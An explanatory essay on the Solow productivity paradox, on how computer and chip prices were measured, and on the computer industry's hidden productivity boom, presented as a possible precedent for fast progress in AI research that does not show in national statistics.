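# The computer industry's productivity boom during the Solow paradox as a precedent for AI research

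## The Solow paradox and what it is asked to show about AI

The Solow paradox, or productivity paradox, is the mismatch between the spread of computers through American business in the 1970s and 1980s and weak productivity growth in the same years. It is named after Robert Solow, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who remarked on it in 1987. Economists argued about the cause for more than a decade, and the argument has resumed, now about artificial intelligence (AI).

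During the slowdown, American makers of computers and semiconductors raised their own productivity by tens of percent a year, while productivity in the rest of the economy barely grew. Some people see this as a precedent for AI, which they think could advance very fast inside the companies that develop it before much of the effect appears in the national figures.

### Output per hour and the part left over

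Productivity compares what an industry or country produces with what it uses to produce it. Labor productivity is inflation-adjusted output per hour worked. Growth in multifactor productivity (MFP), which many economists call total factor productivity, is the part of output growth left over after accounting for growth in labor and capital (machines, buildings, software and the like). Quantities of different goods and services can't be added together directly, so statisticians divide the money buyers spend by a price index to get real output. A price index used this way is called a deflator.

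Suppose a bakery sells $100,000 of bread in one year and $121,000 in the next, and its staff work 2,000 hours in each. Bread prices rose 10 percent in between. Dividing $121,000 by 1.10 gives $110,000 in first-year prices, so real output rose 10 percent. Hours did not change, so labor productivity rose 10 percent as well, from $50 an hour to $55. But the bakery also bought ovens, which raised its capital by 15 percent. Leave flour aside, and let wages make up two-thirds of its costs and capital one-third. The new ovens then account for a third of 15, or 5 points of the growth. The other 5 points are MFP. In general:

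MFP growth = output growth − (labor's share × growth in hours) − (capital's share × growth in capital)

Rearranging the terms shows that labor productivity growth equals MFP growth plus capital's share times the growth in capital per hour, which economists call capital deepening. Official statisticians now also adjust for changes in workers' skills.

MFP is a remainder, so it includes the effects of everything that wasn't counted. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Office of Productivity and Technology*, traces the method to a model that Solow introduced, and its list of what can raise MFP includes new technology but also economies of scale, better management and the movement of resources to better uses. Measurement errors also affect MFP. If bread prices had really risen 5 percent instead of 10, the bakery's real output would have grown by about 15 percent and its MFP by about 10, twice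 the earlier figure, with no change in how the bakery worked. An error that large is unlikely for bread, but for a product that changes as fast as a computer, the choice of deflator can determine the whole result.

### One sentence in a book review

*We'd Better Watch Out* (Solow, 1987) is a New York Times review of *Manufacturing Matters*, by Stephen Cohen and John Zysman of the University of California, Berkeley. Solow agreed with the book's main thesis that the United States could not give up manufacturing and live on services, because it could never sell enough services abroad to pay for the goods it would have to import.

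The disagreement was about what had gone wrong with American manufacturing. Cohen and Zysman believed that programmable automation had revolutionized factories and that American industry had failed to exploit it. They added that they did not need to show a break in the pattern of productivity growth, since the effect would depend on how well firms used the new machines. Solow called this a cop-out. He pointed out that everyone felt they were living through a technological revolution, yet productivity growth had slowed everywhere during it, even in Japan, which had overtaken American industry. He then wrote the line that people remember: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics."

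Solow's remark was about the factories and offices that used computers. His review does not mention the firms that made them, which matters when people now apply the remark to AI.

According to David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, this "offhand" comment became the leading economic puzzle of the late twentieth century almost overnight. Triplett (1998), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox*, separates two questions that people tend to confuse. One is why output was not growing faster as firms invested more in computers. The other is whether computers would end a slowdown that had begun around 1973, and Triplett thinks this question gave the line its resonance. The economist Zvi Griliches, whom Triplett quotes as a dissenter, thought the slowdown was a real problem "but not a computer problem", and that it had more to do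 with what was happening to science and inventiveness.

### How large the slowdown was

The standard figures from the time come from Baily and Gordon's *The Productivity Slowdown, Measurement Issues, and the Explosion of Computer Power* (1988), which compares the postwar boom with the years after 1973 for private business outside farming.

| Average growth, percent per year | 1948–73 | 1973–87 | Change |
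|---|---|---|---|
| Output per hour, nonfarm business | 2.45 | 0.84 | −1.61 |
| – manufacturing | 2.82 | 2.52 | −0.30 |
| – everything else | 2.32 | 0.25 | −2.07 |
| MFP, nonfarm business | 1.68 | 0.22 | −1.46 |
| – manufacturing | 2.03 | 1.68 | −0.35 |
| – everything else | 1.55 | −0.30 | −1.85 |

Output per hour doubles in about 29 years at 2.45 percent annual growth, and in about 83 years at 0.84 percent. The gap between growth in output per hour and growth in MFP is roughly the contribution of capital deepening, which was 0.77 points a year before 1973 and 0.62 after. Workers went on getting more equipment at nearly the old pace, while MFP growth collapsed. This fits Triplett's view that Solow must have been talking about MFP.

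Productivity growth in manufacturing had almost recovered by 1987, but in the rest of the economy it had not. Baily and Gordon traced part of this split to computers. Official data showed "enormous productivity gains in the manufacture of computers" but very little improvement from using them, and they wondered what "black hole" the computers were disappearing into.

Baily and Gordon thought that measurement error explained at most about a third of the productivity slowdown, or 0.5 of 1.6 percentage points. Statisticians have always missed some improvements in quality, but a constant error lowers measured growth equally before and after 1973, so only an error that got worse after 1973 can help explain the slowdown. The slowdown lasted into the 1990s. On later official data, David put labor productivity growth at 0.83 percent a year for 1988–96 and multifactor productivity growth at 0.11 percent.

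David sorted the explanations for the paradox into three groups: the statistics were missing the gains, enthusiasts had oversold computers and exaggerated the scale of the spending, or the gains were real but would come late. He favored the last, arguing that a technology as general as electricity or computing needs new plant, new skills and new forms of organization, which take decades to put in place. He also pointed out that fast innovation alongside slow growth in multifactor productivity (MFP) was nothing new. From the 1830s to the 1880s, most American labor productivity growth came from added capital, and little came from MFP growth.

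### The argument about AI

The producing sector consists of the industries that make a technology. For computing, these are computer and semiconductor manufacturers, and for AI, they are the companies that develop AI models. The using sector consists of all other industries, which buy and use the technology. Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did.

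People who doubt that transformative AI is close often point to national productivity. Social Europe's *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* bases part of its case for doubt on a measure by which US labor productivity grew only 0.2 percent in a year. However, the headline rate has picked up since 2022, for reasons that economists dispute.

The reasoning behind such doubts is clearest when it uses revenue instead of productivity. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) observed that the world's knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year. He argued that companies would be spending trillions on AI models if the models could do the same work, but AI companies' revenue was orders of magnitude lower. He dismissed the usual explanation, that new technologies take a long time to spread, as "cope". Firms already take the risk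 of hiring strangers, he argued, and a model with a person's abilities would be easier to take on because it could read the firm's files in minutes and every copy would be as good as the one already vetted.

This is a strong argument against the view that current models could already do most jobs and firms are merely slow to notice. It is much weaker against the view that current models cannot do most jobs but will improve very quickly.

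Within a year Patel's view had changed. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, still rates current models worse than people at almost everything. GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics but cannot take over as Patel's video editor. However, Patel now expects AI to get good at AI research early because, like mathematics, it offers many results that a machine can check. Better AI research would then yield models that are better at everything else. On this view, modest AI sales and flat productivity statistics are roughly what one would expect shortly before those improvements.

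*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) rejects but fairly summarizes the view that AI progress could happen almost entirely inside data centers, however quickly other industries adopt AI, and take the rest of the world by surprise. People who hold this view cite the computer industry as a precedent because its productivity seems to have grown rapidly while the national figures showed little sign of it.

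This differs from David's answer to Solow, though both involve a wait. In David's account, the gains arrive late because users need decades to reorganize. The economists Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson made a related point about AI, that optimism about a technology's future does not contradict disappointment with past statistics. Patel calls it "cope" to blame AI's small economic effect on slow users. That complaint does not apply to the reply from AI research, which does not depend on the models already being good enough for most jobs.

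### Three claims

The appeal to the computer industry combines three claims, and it is possible to accept any one of them and reject the others.

1. A producing sector can advance very fast while national productivity figures stay flat.
2. Such progress can be transformative before it spreads to the using sector.
3. AI research resembles the computer and chip industries closely enough for their history to apply.

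Claim 1 is a matter of measurement and arithmetic, and Baily and Gordon's split between making and using computers already supports it. But even if it is true, it shows only that flat national figures are equally compatible with very rapid progress at AI companies and with its absence. How informative the figures are depends on whether AI first automates ordinary work or AI research. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, by the researchers Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, argues that AI will take over a large share of ordinary work before it can fully replace researchers, because a researcher's job also requires long projects, coordination with other people and often work with physical equipment. If so, waves of automation would be obvious to everyone well before AI had transformative effects, and their absence from the statistics would be real evidence that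 such effects are some way off. If AI research is automated first, as Patel now expects, their absence is very weak evidence of that.

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society, so progress that stays inside one industry cannot, strictly, be transformative yet. Claim 2 must therefore mean either that the producing sector could do things with enormous consequences before the using sector had adopted much AI, or that its progress could go far enough for a wider transformation to follow soon. Fast progress in one sector does not guarantee either. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* gives a toy example, following the economist William Baumol, of an economy that consists of writing think-pieces and constructing buildings, where AI speeds up only the writing. If each takes half of all work and people want the two in fixed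 proportions, making writing 100 times faster cuts the work needed for one unit of each from 1 to 0.505. The economy can then roughly double, and even an infinite speed-up in writing could not more than double it.

Those who believe claim 2 answer that AI research differs from writing in this respect because it produces a more capable worker for every sector, including construction. Patel's example is the general improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-6, which Patel thinks automated research could repeat within a single year. That may be right, but the argument then depends on this feature of AI, and the history of computers supports it only to the extent that computers had the same feature.

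For claim 3, the most important feature is probably the research feedback loop, in which a technology is used in the research that improves it. Engineers design chips on computers, so the computer industry had this loop too, and the open question is how much stronger it is in AI. Patel cites METR, an independent evaluation organization that spent three months inside Anthropic. METR concluded that the company was progressing on well-defined tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, and that most of the acceleration was likely due to its use of AI. Erdil and Barnett expect such a loop to stall when it runs short of computing power for experiments. Reed worries that models get good only at what they can practice, and that for most tasks outside coding, the practice material does not exist until someone deploys the models in real businesses. If Reed is right, AI developers depend on the using sector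 for improvement and could not get far ahead of it.

The people in this dispute disagree less than their slogans suggest. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) asked Erdil and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo how likely it is that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, will produce systems more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil said around 20 percent and Kokotajlo said more than 50 percent.

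## How computer prices were measured, and why the boom was missing from official data until 1985

Whether American computer makers had a productivity boom depends on how statisticians convert their dollar sales into a quantity of computers. Until December 1985, the official method did not count a better machine sold at the same price as more output. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the national accounts, knew that computers were getting cheaper for what they did but had no satisfactory way to measure by how much. It therefore assumed their price never changed and held its price index for computers at 100.

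With the deflator fixed at 100, real output equals sales. Suppose a company sells 1,000 computers at $500,000 each in two successive years, with the same staff, and the second year's machines are twice as fast. BEA would have recorded no growth in output or productivity. If the company had also cut its price by 10 percent, BEA would have recorded a 10 percent fall in both. Foss, Manser and Young (1993) write in *Introduction to "Price Measurements and Their Uses"* that the assumption of constant prices became "increasingly untenable" as businesses bought more computers and prices kept plummeting.

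The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which collects most of the prices used in the national accounts, had no better measure of computer prices. Gordon (1990) complained in *Computer Processors and Peripherals* that the bureau's producer price index covered hundreds of less important kinds of machinery but no computers. The BLS began a pilot study in 1987, which Sinclair and Catron (1990) describe in *An experimental price index for the computer industry*, but did not introduce a regular index until January 1991.

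The usual BLS procedure would not have worked well for computers anyway. When a product changed substantially and the producer could not say what the change had cost, the BLS attributed the whole of any price increase to better quality. If the new model was cheaper, the BLS assumed that quality had not changed and counted the difference as a price cut. For a computer that was both cheaper and much better, it would therefore have recorded the lower price but not the improvement.

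### The index built with IBM

BEA and IBM developed the replacement, a hedonic price index. It uses regression, a statistical method that estimates how much each of several factors contributes to an outcome, to hold a product's measured characteristics constant. Landefeld and Grimm (2000), in *A Note on the Impact of Hedonics and Computers on Real GDP*, compare it to pricing strawberries by weight instead of by the box.

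The researchers started from published list prices and specifications for 1972 to 1984. For mainframes, the large central computers that businesses then used, they took two characteristics of the processor: how much memory it had and how fast it carried out instructions. They treated disk drives, printers and displays in a similar way. They then estimated an equation relating each model's price to its characteristics. In the form that most studies of computers use, it looks like this:

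log(price) = constant + a × log(speed) + b × log(memory) + year term + error

The coefficient *a* is roughly the percentage by which price rises when speed rises by 1 percent and memory stays the same, and *b* is the equivalent for memory. The price index comes from the year term, which measures how much the price of a machine with given speed and memory has changed since the starting year.

If *a* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.3, the equation implies that a new model with twice the speed and twice the memory of last year's would have cost 2^0.9, or about 1.87, times as much at last year's prices. If it sells for the same price as last year's model, the quality-adjusted price has fallen by about 46 percent. Statisticians can either estimate what a new model would have cost in the earlier year, as in this example, or read the price change from the equation's year term.

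In real computer markets, old and new technology were on sale together, and a new machine often gave more speed and memory per dollar than older models whose prices had not yet come down. The researchers therefore allowed separate price levels for machines built on the old technology and on the new.

The resulting index fell 83 percent between 1972 and 1984, or about 14 percent a year. BEA at first extended it back to 1969, and later to 1959. The index left out personal computers and minicomputers, which were smaller and cheaper than mainframes. This gap grew as mainframes fell from 97 percent of computer purchases in 1969 to 46 percent in 1984, by Gordon's figures. BEA added personal computers in 1987 with an index that fell 16 percent a year. The economists Ernst Berndt and Zvi Griliches estimated the fall at about 25 percent a year.

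IBM had an interest in an index that showed its products improving quickly, so outside checks matter. Stephen Oliner did one using the asking prices of used IBM mainframes, and Foss and colleagues report that the results supported the measured rate of price decline. Gordon used two other sources, one of them the trade magazine *Computerworld*, to build an index for mainframe and minicomputer processors, which fell 21.8 percent a year from 1951 to 1984. The processor part of BEA's index fell about 20 percent a year.

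### Two worked examples

Baily and Gordon illustrate the adjustment with a new computer that costs 10 percent less than the old one and, according to the regression, has 40 percent higher quality. They add the two figures to get a price fall of 50 percent. Dividing is more accurate. The buyer pays 0.9 times the old price for 1.4 times the computer, and 0.9 ÷ 1.4 is 0.64, a fall of about 36 percent. Adding overstates the fall because it values the extra quality at the old machine's price, although computing has since become cheaper. The two methods give nearly the same answer for changes of a few percent, but the gap is large for computers. If the maker sells as many machines as before, its real output rises 40 percent when the price change is calculated by dividing and 80 percent when it is calculated by adding. Under BEA's old method, real output would have fallen 10 percent.

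Their other example compares two IBM machines directly, without a regression. The 7070, introduced in 1960, and the 4381-2, introduced in 1984, each cost about $0.5 million, but the later machine had 1,452 times the calculating power. The price of a calculation therefore fell by more than 99.9 percent in 24 years. On average, buyers got about 35 percent more calculation for their money each year, which means the price of a calculation fell by about 26 percent a year. Because the price index stayed at 100, the official data counted the two machines as equal amounts of output.

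The 26 percent is higher than BEA's figure partly because it measures only raw calculating power. Customers also buy memory, printers and disk drives, and BEA's index for complete systems fell more slowly than its index for processors. The result also depends on which two machines are compared. But the comparison does show that the boom is not an artifact of the regression.

### How well other estimates agree

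Landefeld and Grimm list more than a dozen hedonic estimates of the fall in computer prices, ranging from 14 percent a year for mainframes in 1972–84 to 40 percent a year for laptops in 1990–98. Much of that spread arises because the estimates cover different machines and years. But another estimate for mainframes in 1972–84 was 19 percent, so the exact rate is uncertain even for the same type of machine and period.

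The traditional alternative is a matched-model index, which tracks the prices of identical models from one period to the next and ignores models sold in only one. It needs no regression, and critics of hedonic methods tend to trust it more. Landefeld and Grimm describe a test in which Ana Aizcorbe, Carol Corrado and Mark Doms applied both methods to personal computers.

| Average fall in price, percent per year, late 1994 to late 1998 | Matched models | Hedonic index |
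|---|---|---|
| Desktops | 30.6 | 31.0 |
| Notebooks | 24.6 | 26.3 |
| Weighted average | 29.1 | 29.8 |

The agreement is close because makers had to cut the price of a computer with last year's processor as soon as a better one arrived. A matched-model index can therefore pick up the improvement through the drop in the older machine's price.

The matched-model method doesn't always work this well. Gordon pointed out that firms may discount old models while still reporting the list price, or may keep the price unchanged while sales dwindle. In *Panel Discussion*, a record of a 1990 debate discussed below, Griliches puts the fall in matched-model prices at about 20 percent a year, against 30 percent for hedonic ones. *A Reconsideration of Hedonic Price Indices with an Application to PCs* found that matched-model indexes for personal computers showed no price fall on average, while the hedonic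 index fell steeply every year. The models that leave the market tend to be those whose prices are falling, and a matched-model index drops them. Aizcorbe and colleagues collected prices every quarter and weighted them by current sales, which probably caught most of the price cuts before the models disappeared.

*Reassessing the US Quality Adjustment to Computer Prices* suggests that conventional hedonic indexes overstated the fall in personal computer prices before 2000 because people bought more speed and memory than they needed, expecting future software to require it. This may well be right for the 1990s, but a fall of 30 percent a year would still be unusually fast unless the correction were very large.

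### Denison's objections

Edward Denison of the Brookings Institution, a founder of growth accounting and a former head of the national accounts at BEA, thought the new index was a mistake. He debated it with Griliches and others at a conference in Washington in March 1990. *Panel Discussion*, by Denison, Hulten and colleagues, records the debate in the speakers' own words. Denison called the index "neither fish nor fowl" because it measured neither what computers cost to make nor what they contributed to their users' output.

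To illustrate the second failing, he compared two new computers that each do twice the work of an old one. One needs half as much labor to run as the old computer, and the other needs twice as much. Output per worker is four times as high with the first as with the second, yet BEA would count each as two old computers, because its regression accounted for speed and memory but not for the staff, software and buildings that a computer needs.

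He also objected that the extra computers went to less valuable uses. By his calculation, the price of a computer relative to other goods in 1988 was 4 percent of its 1973 level. People had started using computers for jobs that would not have been worth doing at the 1973 price, yet the index gave each unit of computing the same value as before. He also suspected that the typical owner used a shrinking share of a machine's capabilities.

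Griliches replied that computers were not a special case. Price collectors already have to adjust when a coffee brand changes the amount of chicory in its mixture, and better upholstery in a car has a market price even though some buyers don't care about it. He agreed that a better measure of performance would give a better regression, but saw this as a question of how to carry out the method. He added that the poor measurement of many other goods was no reason to measure computers badly too.

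Jack Triplett, then at BEA, had a more theoretical answer to the charge that the index matched neither cost nor usefulness. In a competitive market, buyers pay for extra speed until its value to them equals its price, and makers supply it until its production cost equals its price. Cost and usefulness are then both proportional to price, so a statistician does not have to choose between them. Denison accepted the logic for machines on sale at the same time. But a discontinued model has no current price, so someone has to estimate one, and different methods give different answers. That is a good reason to distrust comparisons over several decades, and Griliches did not think they were really possible either.

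Denison's example of the labor-saving computer seems right to me as a point about users—

but much less so as a point about makers. Whether a customer needs one operator or four has little bearing on how many machines of a given speed and memory the manufacturer's staff turn out in an hour. The same goes for machines that sit idle in offices. Baily and Gordon add that idle machines are what one would expect once computers are cheap, and that the remedy is to value each year's computing at that year's price.

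The underlying disagreement was about what productivity figures are for. Denison wanted to measure capital by the consumption that savers had given up to pay for it, so that every gain from better technology would count as technical progress. Baily and Gordon calculated that applying his approach in full to nonelectrical machinery, the industry group that then included computers, would turn a 120 percent rise in output between 1973 and 1986 into a 2 percent fall and set productivity growth at zero by definition. Griliches wanted to know in which industry the progress had happened, which could not be determined with Denison's method. Charles Hulten of the University of Maryland argued that both were right, about different questions. An invention raises output immediately, and the extra income then pays for more capital, which raises output again. Griliches was measuring the first gain, while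 Denison wanted to credit technology with both.

Comparing computer makers with everyone else requires answering Griliches's question. Foss and colleagues report that none of the other panelists shared Denison's view that BEA's index was inappropriate. Even Denison did not doubt that computers had become much cheaper. His preferred index, which linked old and new models while both were on sale, showed a drop he called sharp but much smaller than BEA's.

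### Fixed weights and chained weights

Griliches thought the computer index was sound, but he conceded Denison's point that BEA misused it by adding up the whole economy's output at the prices of a single year, 1982.

The problem appears in a made-up economy that spends $10 billion a year on computers and $90 billion on everything else. Computer prices fall 20 percent a year, the quantity sold rises 25 percent, and nothing else changes, so spending on computers stays at $10 billion. A sensible measure would show the same growth every year, but valuing everything at the starting year's prices makes growth appear to accelerate. Measured this way, growth is 0.3 percent ten years before the starting point, 2.5 percent at the start, and 12.7 percent ten years later. The last figure is so high because statisticians are still counting each computer at its price from ten years earlier.

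A similar distortion occurred in the national accounts. In 1969, office and computing machines made up 6.1 percent of business spending on equipment but only 1.6 percent when valued at 1982 prices. In 1986 they made up 11.3 percent of spending and 22.9 percent at 1982 prices. Baily and Gordon estimated that the distortion added 0.8 percentage points to the growth of real gross national product (GNP) in the year to mid-1988. Gordon (1987), in *The Postwar Evolution of Computer Prices*, found that between 1957 and 1971 the price of computers fell 29 percent and the price of other office machines rose 8 percent, yet the official deflator for the two together rose 157 percent.

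A chained index solves this by using the prices of each pair of neighboring years and multiplying the yearly changes together. In the made-up economy, it gives about 2.3 percent growth every year. BEA adopted chained weights for its main output measure in 1995, and the switch cut measured growth in the 1991–95 expansion by half a percentage point a year. Falling computer prices accounted for about three-fifths of that cut.

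### Chips and imported parts

Griliches's other concession was about what computer makers buy. Suppose a maker sells $100 million of computers and pays $40 million for chips, so its own contribution, or value added, is $60 million. The next year the dollar figures are the same, but quality-adjusted computer prices have fallen 20 percent and chip prices 30 percent. At first-year prices, the maker has sold $125 million of computers and used $57 million of chips, so its value added has risen 13 percent to $68 million. If statisticians wrongly assume that chip prices haven't changed, they subtract only $40 million, and value added seems to rise 42 percent.

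When the chips are American, this mistake credits computer makers with chip makers' progress but does not change the national total. When the chips are imported, it counts the progress of foreign factories as American productivity growth, which Griliches accepted was happening. BEA also admitted that a lack of import prices biased its manufacturing figures, and Baily and Gordon predicted that revisions would show somewhat slower growth in manufacturing productivity for 1979–85.

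Official data greatly understated the fall in chip prices. In *Sources of Price Decline in Computer Processors* (1993), Dulberger, an economist at IBM, compared the BLS index for memory chips with indexes she built from market-research data. Between 1977 and 1988 the official index fell about 5 percent a year, while her chained indexes mostly fell about 32 percent. When she imitated the BLS method, which kept weights fixed for years at a time, the fall was 12 percent a year, so the weights explain a large part of the gap.

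Dulberger attributed much of the rest to the BLS adding new chips to its sample too late. Memory chips lose most of their value in their first few years, and the price of an obsolete one can even rise. The price of a 64-kilobit chip fell from $5.69 in 1982 to $1.09 in 1985, while that of the old 4-kilobit chip rose from $1.68 to $3.75. In her data for the main type of memory chip, adding each new generation four or five years late reduced the measured price decline from about 33 percent a year to between 2 and 7 percent. She could not confirm that the BLS had added chips late, because it kept its weights and entry dates confidential.

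Holdway (2001), in *An Alternative Methodology*, explains that major producers of computer processors did not give the BLS their prices, so the official microprocessor index mostly followed chips for other uses, such as phones and cars. From 1984 to 1996 it fell 2.9 percent a year, or about 30 percent in total, while an index that BEA built from purchased data fell 35.3 percent a year, or more than 99 percent in total. The BLS brought in outside price data in January 1997. *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2013) presents evidence that, after that, the official index may again have substantially understated price declines.

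These errors make it hard to divide the boom between computer makers and chip makers, or to say exactly how much of it took place in the United States. But they give little reason to doubt that it happened, because the error in chip prices understated progress.

### What the figures contained in 1987

The new computer price index entered all official output and productivity data in early 1986. Before then, most of the computer makers' own progress had been missing from the data. Their gains were therefore already in the statistics when Solow wrote, in a 1987 review, that the computer age was missing from them.

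The new computer price index raised measured economic growth only a little. Foss and colleagues report that it raised real GNP growth for 1982–88 from 3.8 to 4.1 percent a year, and some of that increase came from the fixed 1982 weights. Gordon had calculated in 1987 that, because Americans' purchases of computers were only 0.8 percent of GNP in 1984, even an error of 20 percent a year in computer prices would move the price index for the whole economy by only 0.16 percentage points a year.

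## How fast computer and chip makers' productivity grew, and why the total barely moved

The multiplication behind Gordon's 0.16 points also explains why an industry can have a productivity boom that hardly affects the national figures. The most useful calculation for this period is in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s* (2000), by the Federal Reserve Board economists Oliner and Sichel. The paper is mainly about why American productivity sped up after 1995, but its figures start in 1974.

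### Three sectors and their weights

Oliner and Sichel divide private business outside farming into chip makers, computer makers and everyone else. They assume that chip makers sell everything they make to the other two groups, which sell only finished goods and services. Real firms also buy steel, electricity and advertising from one another, but Oliner and Sichel leave those purchases out because only the flow of chips matters much for their question. Total MFP growth is then:

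total MFP growth = (computer makers' weight × their MFP growth) + (everyone else's weight × their MFP growth) + (chip makers' weight × their MFP growth)

An industry's output weight, also called its Domar weight, is its sales divided by the output of the whole economy, here nonfarm business, with both in current dollars. The weights of computer makers and all other industries except chip makers add up to 100 percent, because together those industries sell all the final output. Adding chip makers' weight brings the total above 100 percent.

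The formula needs a separate term for chip makers' gains, and this isn't double counting, even though the price of a computer already includes the chips inside it. If chip makers learn to produce 10 percent more chips with the same staff and equipment while the other two groups don't improve, the economy can use the extra chips to make more goods, or it can make the same number of chips as before and move the spare workers to other jobs. Either way, total output rises with no increase in total labor or capital. The terms for the other two groups would miss this gain, because neither group has become better at turning its inputs into output.

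### Inferring productivity from prices

Measuring an industry's MFP growth directly requires good data on its output, workers, machines and materials. Oliner and Sichel instead used the dual method, which works from prices and needs much less data.

The method rests on the fact that an industry's revenue equals what it pays for its inputs, if those payments include a normal return on capital. Revenue growth is roughly output growth plus growth in the output price. Growth in payments is roughly growth in the quantity of inputs plus growth in their prices. Setting the two equal and rearranging gives:

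output growth − input growth = growth in input prices − growth in output price

The left-hand side is MFP growth, so the right-hand side must be too. In the earlier bakery example, output grew 10 percent and MFP grew 5 percent. Revenue rose about 20 percent and inputs rose 5 percent, so input prices must have risen about 15 percent. Subtracting the 10 percent rise in the price of bread gives 5 percent again.

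The fall in chip prices accounts for most of the MFP growth calculated for chip makers. If wages and the cost of capital rise 5 percent a year and chip prices fall 26 percent, MFP grows 31 percent a year. Without gains of roughly that size, chip makers would have gone out of business.

The calculation for computer makers has one more step, because they buy chips, which are getting cheaper. If chips make up 20 percent of their costs, chip prices fall 26 percent and other input prices rise 5 percent, then their input prices fall 1.2 percent overall (0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 26). If computer prices fall 13 percent, computer makers' MFP growth is 11.8 percent. Ignoring the cheaper chips would give 18 percent, because it would count chip makers' progress as computer makers' own.

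How productivity growth is split between the two industries does not affect the total. If computer makers in this example have a weight of 1 percent and buy all the chips, chip makers have a weight of 0.2 percent. Computer makers then contribute 0.118 points and chip makers 0.062, for a total of 0.18, the same as 18 percent growth at a weight of 1 percent. Errors in official chip prices therefore have little effect on the total. *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth*, an article by the economists Kevin Stiroh and Robert McGuckin in *Issues in Science and Technology*, makes the same point about the parts that any industry buys.

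Oliner and Sichel took the total from BLS data and set MFP growth for all other producers so that the three contributions added up to it. Their method divides up the official total without changing it.

### The result for 1974–95

| | Weight, 1974–90 (%) | MFP growth, 1974–90 (% a year) | Contribution (points) | Weight, 1991–95 (%) | MFP growth, 1991–95 (% a year) | Contribution (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
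| Computer makers | 1.0 | 11.6 | 0.12 | 1.1 | 11.6 | 0.13 |
| Chip makers | 0.3 | 30.9 | 0.08 | 0.6 | 22.7 | 0.13 |
| Everyone else | 99.0 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 98.9 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Total | | 0.40 | 0.40 | | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Multiplying the average weights by the average growth rates gives slightly different contributions, because Oliner and Sichel multiplied each year's figures and then averaged the results.

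The growth rates are logarithmic, which makes them easy to add but understates fast growth. A rate of 30.9 percent, for example, means an increase of about 36 percent in a year. Over the 17 years from 1974 to 1990, MFP rose about sevenfold for computer makers and about 190-fold for chip makers. It rose less than 4 percent for everyone else, and total MFP rose 7 percent.

Half of that small total came from two industries with a combined weight of 1.3 percent, so the boom did show up in the national figure, but very diluted. To add one more percentage point to the total, the two industries would have needed about 77 extra points of productivity growth a year (1 ÷ 0.013). A doubling is 69 points on a logarithmic scale, so their productivity would have had to more than double every year on top of the growth they already had. All other industries together could have added the same point if their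 productivity had grown 1.01 points faster.

By 1991–95 chip makers' weight in the total had doubled, so their contribution rose even though their MFP growth had slowed. Computer and chip makers together contributed 0.26 of the total's 0.57 points of growth. Their MFP would have had to grow about 59 points faster to add another point to the total.

Falling prices offset much of the growth in the quantity of computers sold, so the industry's share of the economy rose slowly and its productivity growth remained diluted in the total. In Jorgenson's data in *Accounting for Growth in the Information Age* (2004), computer sales rose from $17.3 billion in 1980 to $52.3 billion in 1990, while the price of a computer of constant quality fell 68 percent. The quantity of computers therefore rose to about 9.5 times its 1980 level, but their share of gross domestic product (GDP) rose only from 0.57 to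 0.82 percent.

Oliner and Sichel found the same dilution in the use of computers. The stock of computer hardware in business grew 31.4 percent a year in 1974–90, but hardware accounted for only about 1 percent of business income. Capital deepening from hardware therefore contributed just 0.26 percentage points of the 1.43 percent annual growth in labor productivity. Oliner and Sichel had concluded in 1994 that there was no paradox, only "unrealistic expectations" of equipment that was still a small part of the capital stock. This seems largely right about computers, but it doesn't explain why MFP outside the computer and chip industries had nearly stopped growing. They do not try to explain that, and say that their framework largely attributes the slowdown to a "mysterious deceleration in MFP".

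### Jorgenson's estimates

Dale Jorgenson of Harvard also used the dual method with Domar weights, but his producing sector includes software and communications equipment as well as computers, and his measure of the economy includes the services people get from their own houses and durable goods.

| Contribution to MFP growth, points per year | 1948–73 | 1973–89 | 1989–95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information technology | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
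| – of which computers | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Everything else | 0.95 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Total | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.26 |

Information technology made up 2.35 percent of output in 1973–89 but accounted for more than two-thirds of MFP growth. In 1989–95 it accounted for almost nine-tenths. Jorgenson doesn't report chips separately, so his 0.13 points for computers are best compared with Oliner and Sichel's 0.17 for 1974–90, which combines computer makers with the chips that went into computers. The two estimates are fairly close, given that Jorgenson measures a broader economy, in which computers are a smaller share.

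The boom did not stop the slowdown because the rest of the economy lost more than information technology gained. Information technology's contribution was 0.15 points a year higher after 1973 than in 1948–73, but the contribution of everything else was 0.86 points lower, so the boom made up for about a sixth of the loss.

Jorgenson's estimate agrees with Oliner and Sichel's, but both rely on the government's hedonic price index for computers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had used separate price data. If the index overstated how fast prices fell, both estimates would be too high. The evidence against a large error of that kind comes from studies of used mainframes and matched models.

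### Gordon's estimates

Robert Gordon estimated in *Has the "New Economy" Rendered the Productivity Slowdown Obsolete?* (1999) that computer makers' output per hour grew 17.8 percent a year from 1972 to 1995. Estimating output per hour does not require the dual method, but his figure rests partly on assumptions. He had no quarterly data on hours worked in the industry, so he assumed that they grew 2 points a year faster than hours in durable goods manufacturing as a whole, which he thought was probably generous. He also assumed that computer output grew 20 percent a year before 1982.

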